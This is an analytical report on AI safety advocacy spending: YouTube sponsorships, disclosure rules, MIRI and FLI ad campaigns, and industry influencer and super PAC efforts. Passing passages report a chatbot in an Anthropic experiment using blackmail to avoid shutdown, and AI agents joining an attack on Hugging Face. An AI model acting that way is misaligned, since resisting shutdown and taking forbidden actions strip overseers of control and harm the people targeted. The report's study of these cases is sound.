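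Abramovitch agreed that funders really want viewers to think, change careers, protest and write to governments, but he defended minutes watched as a proxy for engagement. Michael Dickens, another commenter, suspected that a viewer's hundredth minute matters far less than the first. When he ranked the same channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, and Miles fell to 7. Abramovitch asked in reply when Dickens had ever acted on a video of a minute or less. Spartz sided with Abramovitch, arguing that advertisers pay much more per view for long videos, presumably because those viewers are more likely to do what the creator suggests.

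The quality weights drew the most disagreement. Trazzi's YouTube channel had a combined weight of 0.2, a sixtieth of Miles's, even though one of its most popular videos was an interview with Miles. Trazzi's own estimate of his channel's weight was 2.7. Abramovitch had based Miles's high score partly on asking about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, all of whom named Miles first. He had met about 46 of them at a social event or at Mox, a San Francisco venue popular with the AI safety community. Abramovitch acknowledged the bias, but said he wanted to reach people who might work on AI safety, and invited readers to enter their own weights.

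Judging videos by views also rewards whatever title gets the most clicks. Spartz told creators at a Frame event that his video about an Anthropic experiment, in which a chatbot turned to blackmail to avoid being shut down, flopped at first. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. A misleading title could lower the fidelity weight, but only if the person assigning the weight takes the title into account.

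Trazzi also objected that some podcasts buy ads for their own episodes. He argued that if almost all of an episode's views come from ads, its score mostly reflects the price of advertising. Abramovitch replied that the ads already count as a cost, and Chen saw nothing wrong with paying for distribution if it reaches people cheaply. Chen accepted that ads tend to reach less interested viewers, but the formula gives each channel a single audience weight, regardless of how viewers found it.

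A grant can also help a channel grow, which a sponsor who buys one video doesn't pay for. The host of Doom Debates complained that the method compared his start-up costs with the results of older channels. Abramovitch refused to count future growth because every creator would claim it. That is sensible for judging past work, but a funder choosing between a grant and a sponsorship needs to know how much an additional dollar will achieve, and Abramovitch and Chen measured only the average.

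The careers charity 80,000 Hours has better viewing data than most. Its first long video, on a scenario for superintelligence, reached 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours of viewing, according to *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025). If the cost stayed at the $126,000 figure that the charity had given Abramovitch, the video got about 670 minutes of viewing per dollar, before any weighting. The team acknowledged in the discussion of the *Retrospective* that it still had no final measure of success and did not know how much impact it was having.

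Chen had a stake in whether the videos were cost-effective. He disclosed in the newsletter version, *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, that Manifund had funded such videos and might start a fellowship for creators. Mox's early plan for such a fellowship then cited a return of about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar as "an opportunity for attention arbitrage". Chen co-founded Frame, and Trazzi became one of its first fellows.

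### Do viewers know who paid?

The US Federal Trade Commission expects people who endorse a product to disclose any payment that viewers would not expect and that could affect their trust. For videos, the disclosure should appear in the video itself as well as in any description. Britain's advertising code requires ads to be obviously identifiable, and British consumer law forbids passing off paid promotion as ordinary content. The Advertising Standards Authority recommends a plain label such as "Ad". These rules were written for goods and services, so it is unclear how far they cover a nonprofit that pays a creator to warn about extinction. YouTube also tells creators everywhere to declare paid promotion.

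FLI goes further than most sponsors by requiring every creator it funds to disclose its support. The description of the earlier episode, SciShow's *AI Doesn't Need To Be Self-Aware To Be Dangerous*, opens by naming FLI as a partner, but that line doesn't make clear whether FLI paid. If it were the only disclosure, it would fall short of what the FTC advises for product promotions. Rational Animations announced its film as a "partnership" with ControlAI. The known videos identified their backers, but some of the wording was vaguer than regulators would like. There is no known ruling against any of them.

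Disclosure did not satisfy every critic of the ControlAI episode, in which Hank Green, SciShow's co-creator, warned of catastrophe and directed viewers to ControlAI. In a normal sponsorship, a creator reviews a tablet and then advertises a screen protector, but here "the video itself is the advertisement", according to fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025). The blogger also noticed that Green read the CAIS statement almost in full but left out the word "extinction". The omission matters because extinction is the statement's subject. The essay wrongly denies that Nobel laureates signed the statement. Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis both signed it before winning their prizes.

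Carl Brown, a software YouTuber whom ControlAI had approached about working together, said the group seemed to him like a propaganda arm of the AI industry. That is hard to reconcile with ControlAI's campaign to ban what the largest AI companies are trying to build. The group could answer the suspicion more easily if it named its donors.

Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer in a statement that he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", but that he took all sides seriously and wanted his viewers to hear a range of views. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI hype and with Nate Soares of MIRI. Viewers who trust Green's judgement might reasonably have wanted to know that he was not convinced of the central claim of the episode ControlAI paid for.

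Green also said in The Verge's *Hank Green will gladly take billionaire money for education videos* (2026) that brand deals don't work in the middle of classroom videos. He and his brother had just turned Complexly, the company behind SciShow, into a nonprofit that would seek money from crowdfunding and foundations. Green wanted the company's incentives to favour the value of its videos over revenue, but a foundation can care about a script's content as much as a sponsor does.

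### Influencers paid to take the industry's side

Supporters of the AI industry also hire creators. In May 2026, the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, published extracts from a *Wired* investigation into Build American AI, which has ties to OpenAI's president and a16z's founders. Marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the danger of China winning the AI race. Build American AI supplied sample lines written as if the creator had just learned of the threat.

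On 16 November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported a larger operation. Philip Dowdell found more than 80 influencers on X who had probably been paid to share articles in at least two dozen AI campaigns. Some of the articles defended Nvidia's chip sales to China, and others attacked "AI doomers" or accused Anthropic and OpenAI of being "woke". Most of the posts showed no sign of payment, but one disclosed that it was an ad and mentioned Build American AI.

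Model Republic is not a neutral observer, because it belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies, but its evidence is fairly strong. Dowdell traced the links in the posts through a tracking address that appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for each click or sign-up. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred of the links publicly invited others to join the firm's paid programme. Urban Legend declined to comment. The links can't show which client paid for each campaign or prove that every influencer received money.

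On this evidence, ControlAI and FLI have been much more open than the campaigns Dowdell found. But their videos are easy to find because the creators named the two groups as sponsors, and an AI safety group that paid influencers in secret would be as hard to detect as any other secret sponsor. Three of the articles that Urban Legend's influencers promoted took a cautious or pro-safety view of AI, and nobody has established who paid for those promotions.

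## Billboards and cinema ads that warn of extinction

Two organisations ran most of the known outdoor advertising about AI and extinction. The Campaign for AI Safety was active in 2023, and MIRI advertised a book in 2025 and launched a film in November 2026.

### The first billboards, 2023

The earliest documented billboards came from the Campaign for AI Safety, a small group that Nik Samoylov founded to call for a moratorium on more capable AI. In about June 2023, Samoylov announced "fresh billboards" in San Francisco in *Update from Campaign for AI Safety*, so the group had probably put up others earlier. He thanked a supporter, Dee Kathuria, for the wording and design, but did not quote the wording or give the cost. He also asked for donations to advertise in more cities.

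In an earlier newsletter, Samoylov wrote that the group had $2,073.24 in its account and that the campaign cost more than that each week. The group therefore depended on steady new donations or on someone covering the difference.

Samoylov tested messages by surveying people about draft billboards and running a trial radio ad on two stations in Cairns, Australia. He learned from the radio ad that he needed to mention AI several times, because some listeners tuned in halfway through. Later research suggested that the phrase "God-like AI" did not appeal to people, especially older ones.

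In an October 2023 newsletter, the group announced a "small-scale billboard campaign" in London for the government's AI Safety Summit, asking for a pause on AI scaling, the training of ever larger models (Campaign for AI Safety, 2023). It told supporters that ControlAI was running a bigger campaign there. Days before the summit opened, it was still asking for money to pay for its London ads. In the same newsletter, it promoted a supporter's British petition for a worldwide moratorium, which had 48 signatures.

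Some people who worried about AI did not want such ads. When a supporter reposted one of Samoylov's newsletters and declared that the debate over mass outreach was over, a reader replied that careless campaigning could significantly harm later efforts. Another forum user, who agreed with the supporter, answered that only a few months remained to secure a pause that would give humanity a good chance of survival. Two years later MIRI, a much better-known organisation, was also advertising to the general public.

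### MIRI's book campaign, 2025

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came out on 16 September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will kill every human being. In a July 2025 announcement, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI called the book its major attempt to warn policymakers and the general public.

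MIRI planned a billboard in San Francisco and posters in the subways of Washington, New York or both. It asked the public for designs through a competition notice, *IABIED* (2025), named after the initials of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI offered up to four prizes of $1,000 for the billboard, the subway posters and extras such as a T-shirt or a book trailer, and acknowledged that a good design was worth far more to it than that. The notice predates the book's launch, so it doesn't show which ads finally ran.

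MIRI's donors paid for at least part of the launch. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, Duncan Sabien, who works there, listed the book's launch campaign among the things donations had made possible. The publisher may also have paid for some of the ads. No figure for the advertising is public. Sabien said MIRI does not publish exhaustive budgets because it wants to try unusual projects, many of which will fail, without having to justify each one. When a potential donor asked how MIRI could tell which projects had succeeded, Sabien called the book a "slam dunk" but gave no measure.

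The final wording of the ads, like their price, is hard to find, but a public exchange about draft designs gives some idea of what MIRI wanted. One entrant proposed telling passers-by that superintelligence was close, that it would kill everyone and that "we must stop this". One of the people choosing the ads objected to the word "close" because the book takes no firm position on when superintelligence will arrive. He thought the public would hear every claim in an ad as equally confident, and would dismiss the others if the timing turned out to be wrong. The entrant replied that ads need urgency, and that he would rather convince 20 people who felt they had to act immediately than 100 who felt no hurry.

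The objection to "close" was sound, at least for an organisation that expects to campaign for years. But it made MIRI's ad difficult to write, because a warning with no date gives people little reason to act today.

### What sold the book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was an instant *New York Times* bestseller, and both *The New Yorker* and *The Guardian* listed it among the best books of 2025, according to Apple Books. A year after publication, in a piece of the same name, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recalled praise from people as different as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio, and noted that Congressman Brad Sherman had held the book up in Congress in January.

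Some of the coverage was hostile. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk* magazine, found it more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent", and complained that their story had hardly changed since 2008, even though the technology had. Sabien replied that the review got basic facts about the book wrong.

MIRI and its supporters were also trying to increase sales in several other ways, so the book's place on the bestseller list should not be credited to the ads. Pre-orders had opened by early July, before the September ads, and MIRI offered people who pre-ordered two online events, one of them a conversation between Soares and the blogger Tim Urban. Before publication, a participant in an online discussion put pre-orders at about 5,000.

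*Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a supporter's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advised readers that American pre-orders count most towards bestseller lists, that the lists can penalise orders of more than 50 copies, and that about ten copies should be fine. MIRI (2026) later wrote that without the community's help the book might never have made the *New York Times* list. MIRI had a reason to flatter the community, because it was asking the same people to fill cinemas for a documentary, *The AI Doc*, but the pre-order drive supports its claim.

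Even sales figures by city might not isolate the effect of the ads, because the book would probably have sold well anyway in San Francisco, Washington and New York, where many people already follow AI or politics. To measure the effect, MIRI would have had to compare sales in cities where it advertised with sales in similar cities where it didn't, and there is no sign that it did so.

### Satirical billboards with no known sponsor

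Nobody has publicly established who paid for the Replacement.AI billboards, which appeared in San Francisco and in New York's Times Square in 2025, so their cost can't be counted as spending by an AI safety group. "Dan", who fronted the campaign, did not immediately respond to Gazetteer SF's request for an interview, according to its article *So funny we forgot to laugh*. The Center for AI Safety mentioned the billboards as news in one line of its *AI Safety Newsletter* and did not claim any part in them.

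The Replacement.AI campaign posed as a start-up that openly wanted to replace human beings. Futurism took it as a parody of AI companies that advertise by causing offence, such as Artisan, a maker of sales software whose billboards told employers to "Stop Hiring Humans". But the campaign's website also used a language model to help visitors write to their legislators about the lack of AI laws (Broke-Ass Stuart, 2025).

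The sponsor is most likely an advocacy group, given the form for writing to legislators. The satire alone would be poor evidence of this, because a business also put up spoof billboards in San Francisco that year. Abby Connect, which sells receptionist services to small businesses, advertised an imaginary AI that raises children. Its chief executive said he wanted to promote responsible AI, and the billboards also promoted his company.

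### "Do Not Accept", 2026

MIRI's second campaign, made with the agency Don't Panic, was public by 10 November 2026. It treats the race to build superintelligence as a contract that AI companies have signed on everyone's behalf, like the terms and conditions that people accept online without reading. MIRI's chief executive said "the public never agreed to the risks", according to *rcc's Shortform* (rcc, 2026). The plan was to show the campaign's film in cinemas and to advertise outdoors in New York. MIRI is not known to have released a budget, and there are no audience figures yet.

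The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, lists five terms, each beginning "You accept that": AI is already escaping its makers' control, AI companies don't understand how it works, they keep breaking their safety commitments, AI "will very likely kill everyone", and the companies can't stop because someone else might build it first. A line under each term tells visitors they don't have to accept it.

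MIRI supports these terms with news reports, company documents and quotations, some much better than others. Its examples for the first and third terms are recent and specific. For the first, it cites the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents joined. For the third, it contrasts Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause if it lacked adequate safety measures with its 2026 decision to drop that promise.

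For the second term, MIRI quotes Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the design behind today's language models. In a 2020 technical paper, he jokingly attributed the success of some variants of that design to "divine benevolence". The joke fairly reflects how much the field relies on trial and error, but it isn't evidence of how well companies understand their models in 2026.

The fourth term goes further than the first evidence MIRI offers for it, the 2023 CAIS statement. Someone could sign that statement while putting the risk of extinction at 5%. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligence would very likely kill everyone, but their argument is in the book, not the statement.

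Visitors can add their name, email address and town to a message telling AI companies "we do not accept these terms", and can also give their job or reasons. MIRI addresses this message to the companies, whereas ControlAI and Replacement.AI directed people to their legislators. MIRI's approach may suit a charity, given the legal limits on its lobbying. Elsewhere, the site presents the political remedy in a short film about a treaty, with references to Cold War arms control and to MIRI's own work on how countries could verify each other's compliance.

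### Does the film explain enough?

The most detailed public criticism came from rcc, a user of the forum LessWrong who was glad that MIRI was advertising but doubted that the film would convince anyone new to the subject. Neither the film nor the website defines superintelligence, rcc wrote, and viewers might confuse the term with "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI in general.

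rcc also objected that the film says superintelligence threatens everything people love without saying why. The emotional scenes may persuade viewers that extinction would be terrible, which they already believed. They don't connect extinction to superintelligence, which is what the campaign wants people to oppose. Viewers have to visit the website for the argument, and rcc doubted that many would. As a comparison, rcc imagined an ad announcing that scientists were trying to kill you and giving a web address.

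Caleb Biddulph, another user, replied that plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know the idea of murderous AI from films such as *The Terminator*. He thought the term "artificial superintelligence" was more or less self-explanatory, and that mostly people who follow AI news would have heard of the administration's new term. He also thought the movement already had many intellectual introductions to the subject and needed more emotional ones. Seth Herd argued that almost any advertising is better than none, because the absence of ads suggests that few people care.

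rcc accepted the case for emotion but not the appeal to *The Terminator*. Most people's picture of AI comes from bad customer-service chatbots and jokes about their mistakes, rcc argued, so a killer machine seems very remote from the AI they know.

Distrust will probably make some viewers receptive, as Biddulph says, but a viewer can distrust AI companies over jobs, children or electricity bills and still find extinction far-fetched. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketers working on AI safety, found that the public ranks existential risk last among its concerns about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a British trial in which extinction was the least mobilising of the AI harms tested. This makes the film's missing explanation a bigger problem. One more sentence, saying that companies are trying to build machines that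 would outthink people and that the companies don't know how to control, would have answered much of rcc's complaint without making the film less emotional.

### Does such rhetoric encourage violence?

In spring 2026, months before MIRI released the film, industry figures made the more serious accusation that incendiary rhetoric from "doomers" was to blame for a Molotov cocktail attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They included Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The newspaper did not print a response from MIRI or any other advocacy group to the accusation.

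The posts link the suspect to the book, but they don't show that the book caused the attack. The book was a bestseller, and an angry person interested in AI could easily have come across it. Lehane also speaks for one of the companies that MIRI wants governments to stop, so he has an interest in making MIRI's warnings seem dangerous.

MIRI answers implicitly by asking the public to buy a book or sign a message and by calling on governments to negotiate a treaty. Advocates can also point out that others have warned of extinction too. Altman signed the CAIS statement, and MIRI lists his name on the "Do Not Accept" website.

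The accusation still deserves a serious answer. MIRI advertises because it believes words can move people to act, and it can't control how every reader reacts to the claim that a few companies will very likely kill everyone. Giving readers clear, lawful ways to act may reduce the risk of violence. But if advocates had to stay silent about any threat serious enough to provoke a violent person, they could not warn the public about the most serious threats.

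## The Future of Life Institute's "Protect What's Human" television campaign

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched "Protect What's Human", its most expensive announced campaign, on 9 February 2026 in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with two 60-second films called "Hands" and "Wisdom". FLI shares much of MIRI's fear of superintelligence, but it built the campaign around work and children, while MIRI's ads centred on extinction.

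### Up to $8 million

*Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) announced that the campaign "could spend up to $8 million", beginning with six or seven figures in each state. That is a loose commitment, since six figures in each of five states could total as little as $500,000. Press coverage reported the maximum as a firm sum. The National's *'Protect what's human'* (2026) described an $8 million "blitz", and Cardinal & Pine, a North Carolina news site, described an $8 million effort across the five states.

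Cardinal & Pine also reported that FLI was spending $1.2 million in North Carolina on television, streaming and online ads. It gave no source, but it had interviewed FLI's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, so the figure may well have come from FLI. North Carolina has about 11 million of the five states' 30 million people, so at the same rate per resident, ads in all five would cost roughly $3.3 million. To reach $8 million, FLI would have had to spend much more per person elsewhere, add states or pay for later rounds. Hardin wrote that the campaign was "starting in" these five, which is consistent with adding states later.

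The $8 million is more than the $5.8 million FLI spent on all its marketing and communications in 2025, and about 18% of that year's revenue. FLI's 2026 accounts should show whether its marketing costs rose by anything close to that amount.

Television stations' political files are the best place to find recorded spending. "Hands" ends with a call to regulate AI, an issue in both Congress and the states, so stations should treat it as a national issue ad and publish what they charged. But those files don't cover streaming services, and online ad archives may miss some of the spending outside the files. The sum of every station's invoices would therefore be only a minimum for the campaign, and shouldn't be compared with the $8 million as if it were a total. Neither the $8 million, which is FLI's own ceiling, nor the $1.2 million, which is a press figure for one state, counts as recorded spending.

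It is unclear whether FLI bought more airtime after the first round. On its *Communications* page, FLI describes the ads as "kicking off" a wider movement, and most of the later steps it publicised were not ads. It released its Pro-Human AI Declaration in March, and the campaign group Ekō later collected signatures for it with an appeal to "stop the race to replace". By the start of October, FLI had also held a one-day Pro-Human Assembly in Washington for more than 650 leaders and advocates. In early December, FLI still listed "Protect What's Human" among the recent projects on its home page.

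### "Hands" and "Wisdom"

Between them, the two films show farmers running their hands over wheat, carpenters cutting wood, children on bicycles and parents talking to their children. The narrator of "Hands" says that hands built America, and that tools have always made people faster and more capable but never replaced them. The narrator adds that no machine feels proud of its work or can raise a boy to be good, so the hands that built the country must build what comes next. The closing text is "Protect what's human, regulate AI."

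This is shaky as history, because machines replaced most of the labourers who once harvested wheat by hand. The point about pride doesn't help much either, because an employer considering replacing a carpenter may not care whether the machine enjoys the work.

Aguirre made a stronger case to Cardinal & Pine. He said AI companies are promising investors that businesses will be able to replace a large part of their workforce. He argued that a system wouldn't have to do a job as well as a person, because it would cost only cents per hour. He also said companies are aiming to replace people as companions, therapists and lovers, which earlier machines such as the combine harvester could not do. "Hands" leaves out the economics and appeals to pride in skilled work.

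The other film is about growing up. Its narrator asks whether the next generation will have the friends, teachers, coaches and first dates that shaped their parents, whether they will value creativity when an app can imagine anything, and whether they will think for themselves. The narrator adds that bringing up children is work for people, not machines, and that the public deserves a voice in how AI develops.

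If FLI wanted to start from what people already worry about, it chose its subjects well. "Hands" is about job losses, and "Wisdom" is about AI's effect on human relationships. The Seismic Foundation's research found that the public ranks both worries above existential risk, which came last, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

None of the narration that FLI or the press has quoted mentions extinction or superintelligence. FLI is more direct outside the films. Aguirre told Cardinal & Pine that the risks extend "to the human race as a whole" and that there was "a year or two" to bring them under control. On its page for supporters, FLI puts the campaign's slogan above a warning about "uncontrollable AI systems designed to replace humans". FLI's 2024 ad asking Newsom to sign SB 1047 also left out extinction.

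### Megan Garcia's part

Megan Garcia gave the campaign an example of harm that had already happened. Her 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, and she sued Character.AI, which made the chatbot, and Google. FLI calls hers the first such lawsuit in the country against an AI chatbot company. She and the companies later settled out of court. Before the campaign, she had testified to Congress and met Pope Leo XIV.

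In FLI's launch release, Garcia said that families, teachers and doctors should care for children, "not machines designed to get more clicks for money". The National describes her role in the campaign as prominent, but neither it nor Cardinal & Pine, in describing the films, says that she appears in them. She is at least a public supporter whose story reporters can tell alongside the ads.

Garcia also called for putting AI "back under human control". Most parents would probably take that to mean keeping a manipulative chatbot away from a child. When FLI writes about superintelligence, it uses "control" to mean people's ability to correct or stop a system more capable than its makers. The slogan can express both concerns, but a law that did everything Garcia asked for might do nothing to keep superintelligence under control.

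### Why FLI chose this message and these states

FLI said it wanted to take the debate "out of Washington and Silicon Valley". In its release, it argued that regulation has huge support from both parties outside those places, including among Donald Trump's voters, and that the 2026 election debate lacked ordinary people's views. FLI wanted to show that policymakers were out of step with their constituents while industry super PACs spent heavily against regulation. Its newsletter *DoW vs. Anthropic* described the aim as engaging people on what AI will do to their "livelihoods, families, and communities".

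A week before the launch, the Future of Life Institute's *85 seconds to disaster, while AI CEOs play chicken* (2026) had reported a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, in which Trump voters in Republican states favoured candidates who would regulate AI companies. Respondents also agreed more with statements on AI by Pope Leo and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster development. The campaign's films about fathers, sons and manual work suit those voters.

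FLI said it chose the five states because large majorities of their residents already supported AI regulation and several were considering new AI laws. The November 2026 election was probably another reason. All five states were due to elect a US senator, and in four of them the incumbent was not running again. Trump had also won all of them except Maine in 2024. An ad that made AI a local issue in these states could put pressure on candidates without naming them.

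The films don't name a bill either, plausibly because of tax law. A general appeal to "regulate AI" probably doesn't count toward the cap on charities' grassroots lobbying. Under the spending test, that cap is at most $250,000 a year, about a fifth of what FLI reportedly spent in North Carolina alone.

A viewer persuaded by "Hands" knows that FLI wants AI regulated but not which rule to ask for, so a legislator who hears from that viewer could satisfy the demand with almost any AI bill.

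### What happened in the states

In its launch release, FLI said the states' proposals would protect safety, privacy, jobs and healthcare. It didn't name any of the proposals, so it set no target for judging the campaign, such as passing a particular bill in Michigan or blocking one in Kentucky. Cardinal & Pine wrote that FLI wanted to convince North Carolina's lawmakers that they were running out of time. Aguirre said he would ideally want a federal system, but the Trump administration was trying to stop states from regulating AI on their own.

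Three of the state actions that FLI highlighted in its newsletters that spring took place outside the five:

- In Utah, the White House opposed HB 286, which would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans covering risks such as encouraging self-harm. It reportedly pressed Republican legislators to drop the bill, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*.
- In Florida, the authorities opened a criminal investigation of an AI company, which the Future of Life Institute called the first of its kind.
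- In Illinois, legislators passed what FLI called the strongest AI safety bill in America.

FLI also won a partnership in Florida, where Governor Ron DeSantis directed state agencies to work with it on a training curriculum for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, had joined DeSantis at a discussion of AI policy a few weeks earlier. The partnership is much more likely to have come from Tegmark's access to DeSantis than from the ads, which had begun in five other states.

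The National reported on the ads within a day of their launch, and Cardinal & Pine covered them the following month. Neither connected the ads to a vote or a law, and both reports were too early to do so.

Anyone measuring the ads' effect later will have to separate it from other influences. In North Carolina, for example, viewers may also have seen election advertising about AI. Pro-regulation committees tied to Public First had spent $16.6 million by June on congressional races in North Carolina, Texas, Utah and other states, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

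Polls won't show whether the campaign changed opinion either, unless they are designed to measure this. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) believed that most people in the five states already supported regulation before the campaign, so a large majority afterwards would prove little. FLI polled 1,004 likely voters nationwide ten days into the campaign, but only about 90 of them would have lived in the five states if the sample matched the population. That is enough to detect only a very large change, and there was no earlier sample to compare them with.

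### Popular worries and extreme risks

FLI's critics object to the broader strategy of warning about jobs and children when the underlying fear is extinction. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) doesn't discuss these ads, but it begins with FLI's 2023 pause letter. It argues that most "doomers" have since retreated from predicting extinction to predicting the end of all human jobs, even though US unemployment was only 4.3%.

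FLI has kept its call to prohibit superintelligence and added a second message for a different audience. It published the call less than four months before the ads began and repeated it in the declaration a month after the launch, so "retreated" is the wrong word. The unemployment figure is a fair reply to FLI's statement that AI "is already erasing human jobs", though some occupations can shrink while total employment holds up. It is much weaker evidence against Aguirre's prediction for the next few years.

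Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the AI safety movement, is more suspicious of the money. She points out that FLI gave $500,000 to the Center for Humane Technology for AI policy work and "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. She was objecting to *The AI Doc*, in which the centre's co-founder, Tristan Harris, appears to stand between the two main camps. Her criticism is a good one of messengers who look neutral. It applies less to "Protect What's Human", which FLI announced as its own campaign, although someone who sees only a minute of television might know nothing about FLI's other aims.

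Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money for the opposing camps had polarised the field at a time when AI's effects on civil rights needed more attention. Her organisation supports *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, so she evidently doesn't object to working with FLI on shared principles.

Some people who fear extinction from AI see a practical danger in the popular message. Humans in Control, a grassroots group, talks about common-sense rules, accountability and protecting families, as FLI does. In *Announcing Humans in Control*, the group concedes that its volunteers could campaign for policies that don't reduce the risks it cares about. It tries to prevent this with training and clear core messages, but FLI can't train people who see its television ads.

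Aguirre says the concerns call for much the same rules. He compares AI with medicines, which companies must test before selling. He says nobody outside an AI company can now tell whether a new system makes users more likely to consider suicide, and he calls independent testing before release the "bare minimum". The same tests could also measure a system's ability to help with a cyberattack or escape human control, so a rule that parents support for other reasons could also reduce the risks FLI was founded to address.

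That works for chatbots and for some catastrophic risks. It doesn't work for job loss, the subject of "Hands", because a system could pass every safety test and still take a carpenter's job. Aguirre also told Cardinal & Pine that if the law requires AI systems to be safe, they will be. That may be true of a chatbot for teenagers, but FLI wants to prohibit superintelligence because it doubts that anyone yet knows how to make it safe. A legal requirement wouldn't give developers that knowledge, so the law would have to stop them from building the system.

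A halt would come closer to addressing both worries. In his essay *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre argues for preventing the development of superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), and for building other kinds of AI instead. If governments did that, they would keep companies from building the systems most able to replace workers and those most likely to escape control. But "Hands" calls only for regulation, and Florida's form for reporting harmful companion apps is also a kind of regulation.

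## Ads over federal preemption and in the 2026 elections

FLI asked for AI regulation in its television films but did not say whether the states or Congress should write it, which was the main dispute in Washington. Republican leaders in Congress have tried several times since May 2025 to override state AI laws. By 2026 both sides of the dispute were spending millions of dollars on ads for and against candidates, and many of those ads never mentioned AI.

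### A ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill by one vote. One clause would have stopped states and cities for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI, including laws on frontier AI, deepfakes, automated hiring and chatbots. Congress had no federal rules ready to replace them.

The Senate took up the bill under a procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions with no effect on the federal budget. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, therefore rewrote the clause so that states would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to receive federal broadband money.

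Senator Marsha Blackburn mattered most in the end. She is a Republican from Tennessee, which has a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and people's likenesses. She abandoned the deal the next evening, and early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

That margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz voted for removal after losing Blackburn's support, and Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass preemption through the annual defence bill. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, attributes the failure of both attempts to bipartisan opposition. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

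### Two ads for two audiences

The Alliance for Secure AI began a six-figure ad campaign in the Washington area on 30 June 2025, according to The Hill's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025). The group made one ad for conservatives and another for liberals.

The conservative ad ran on Fox News and Newsmax. It opened with a clip from Cruz's podcast, where he asked Elon Musk the odds of "killer robots annihilating humanity" and Musk answered "Likely 20 percent". Steve Bannon then warned that when technology companies talk about productivity, they mean eliminating workers. For MSNBC and CNN, the Alliance used the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein, who called AI the most disruptive thing ever to hit labour markets, and Senator Bernie Sanders, who predicted that today's jobs would be gone in 10 or 15 years.

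Each audience heard from people it was likely to trust, an approach FLI later took with its signatories. Both audiences heard about jobs. In the lines The Hill quotes, only the conservative audience heard about extinction, and neither heard about state laws. An ordinary viewer might not have known what the Alliance wanted, though a Senate aide watching that Monday would have.

The ads had been on the air for less than a day when the Senate voted, so they can hardly have decided the result. By then 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors had written to Congress against the clause. These letters gave Republican senators a reason to oppose it that was unrelated to the dangers of AI, because their own states' officials did not want to lose the power to make law. The Alliance was new and its founder wanted to build a coalition of left and right, so the campaign made more sense as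 a way to introduce the group than as a last attempt to change votes.

### The industry builds an election network

Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by AI investors and executives, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in announced funding. Its largest donors are the venture capital firm a16z and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, along with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The group wants a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. It also wanted to end the debate over whether AI could overpower humanity, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*.

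Leading the Future is modeled on Fairshake, a network of super PACs that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 to reward friendly politicians and punish critics. It passes money to Think Big, which works in Democratic races, and American Mission, which works in Republican ones. KION reported that Meta set up a separate super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to counter state AI regulation.

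Build American AI, a nonprofit offshoot that does not have to name its donors, runs the issue ads. A person familiar with the plans said in Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* that the group intended to spend eight figures on advertising by the spring. According to Common Dreams, it later urged Congress to adopt a March 2026 White House framework that calls for preemption.

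Public records show only a small part of that announced budget. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found, from Google and Meta data, that ads for collecting supporters' contact details had cost between $500,000 and $600,000 by the beginning of March. More than 500,000 people signed up, at roughly a dollar each, and Build American AI described them as "grassroots" advocates. The ads asked people to help the American AI industry "beat China" and keep jobs at home. Someone could support those goals without wanting Congress to cancel their state's AI laws.

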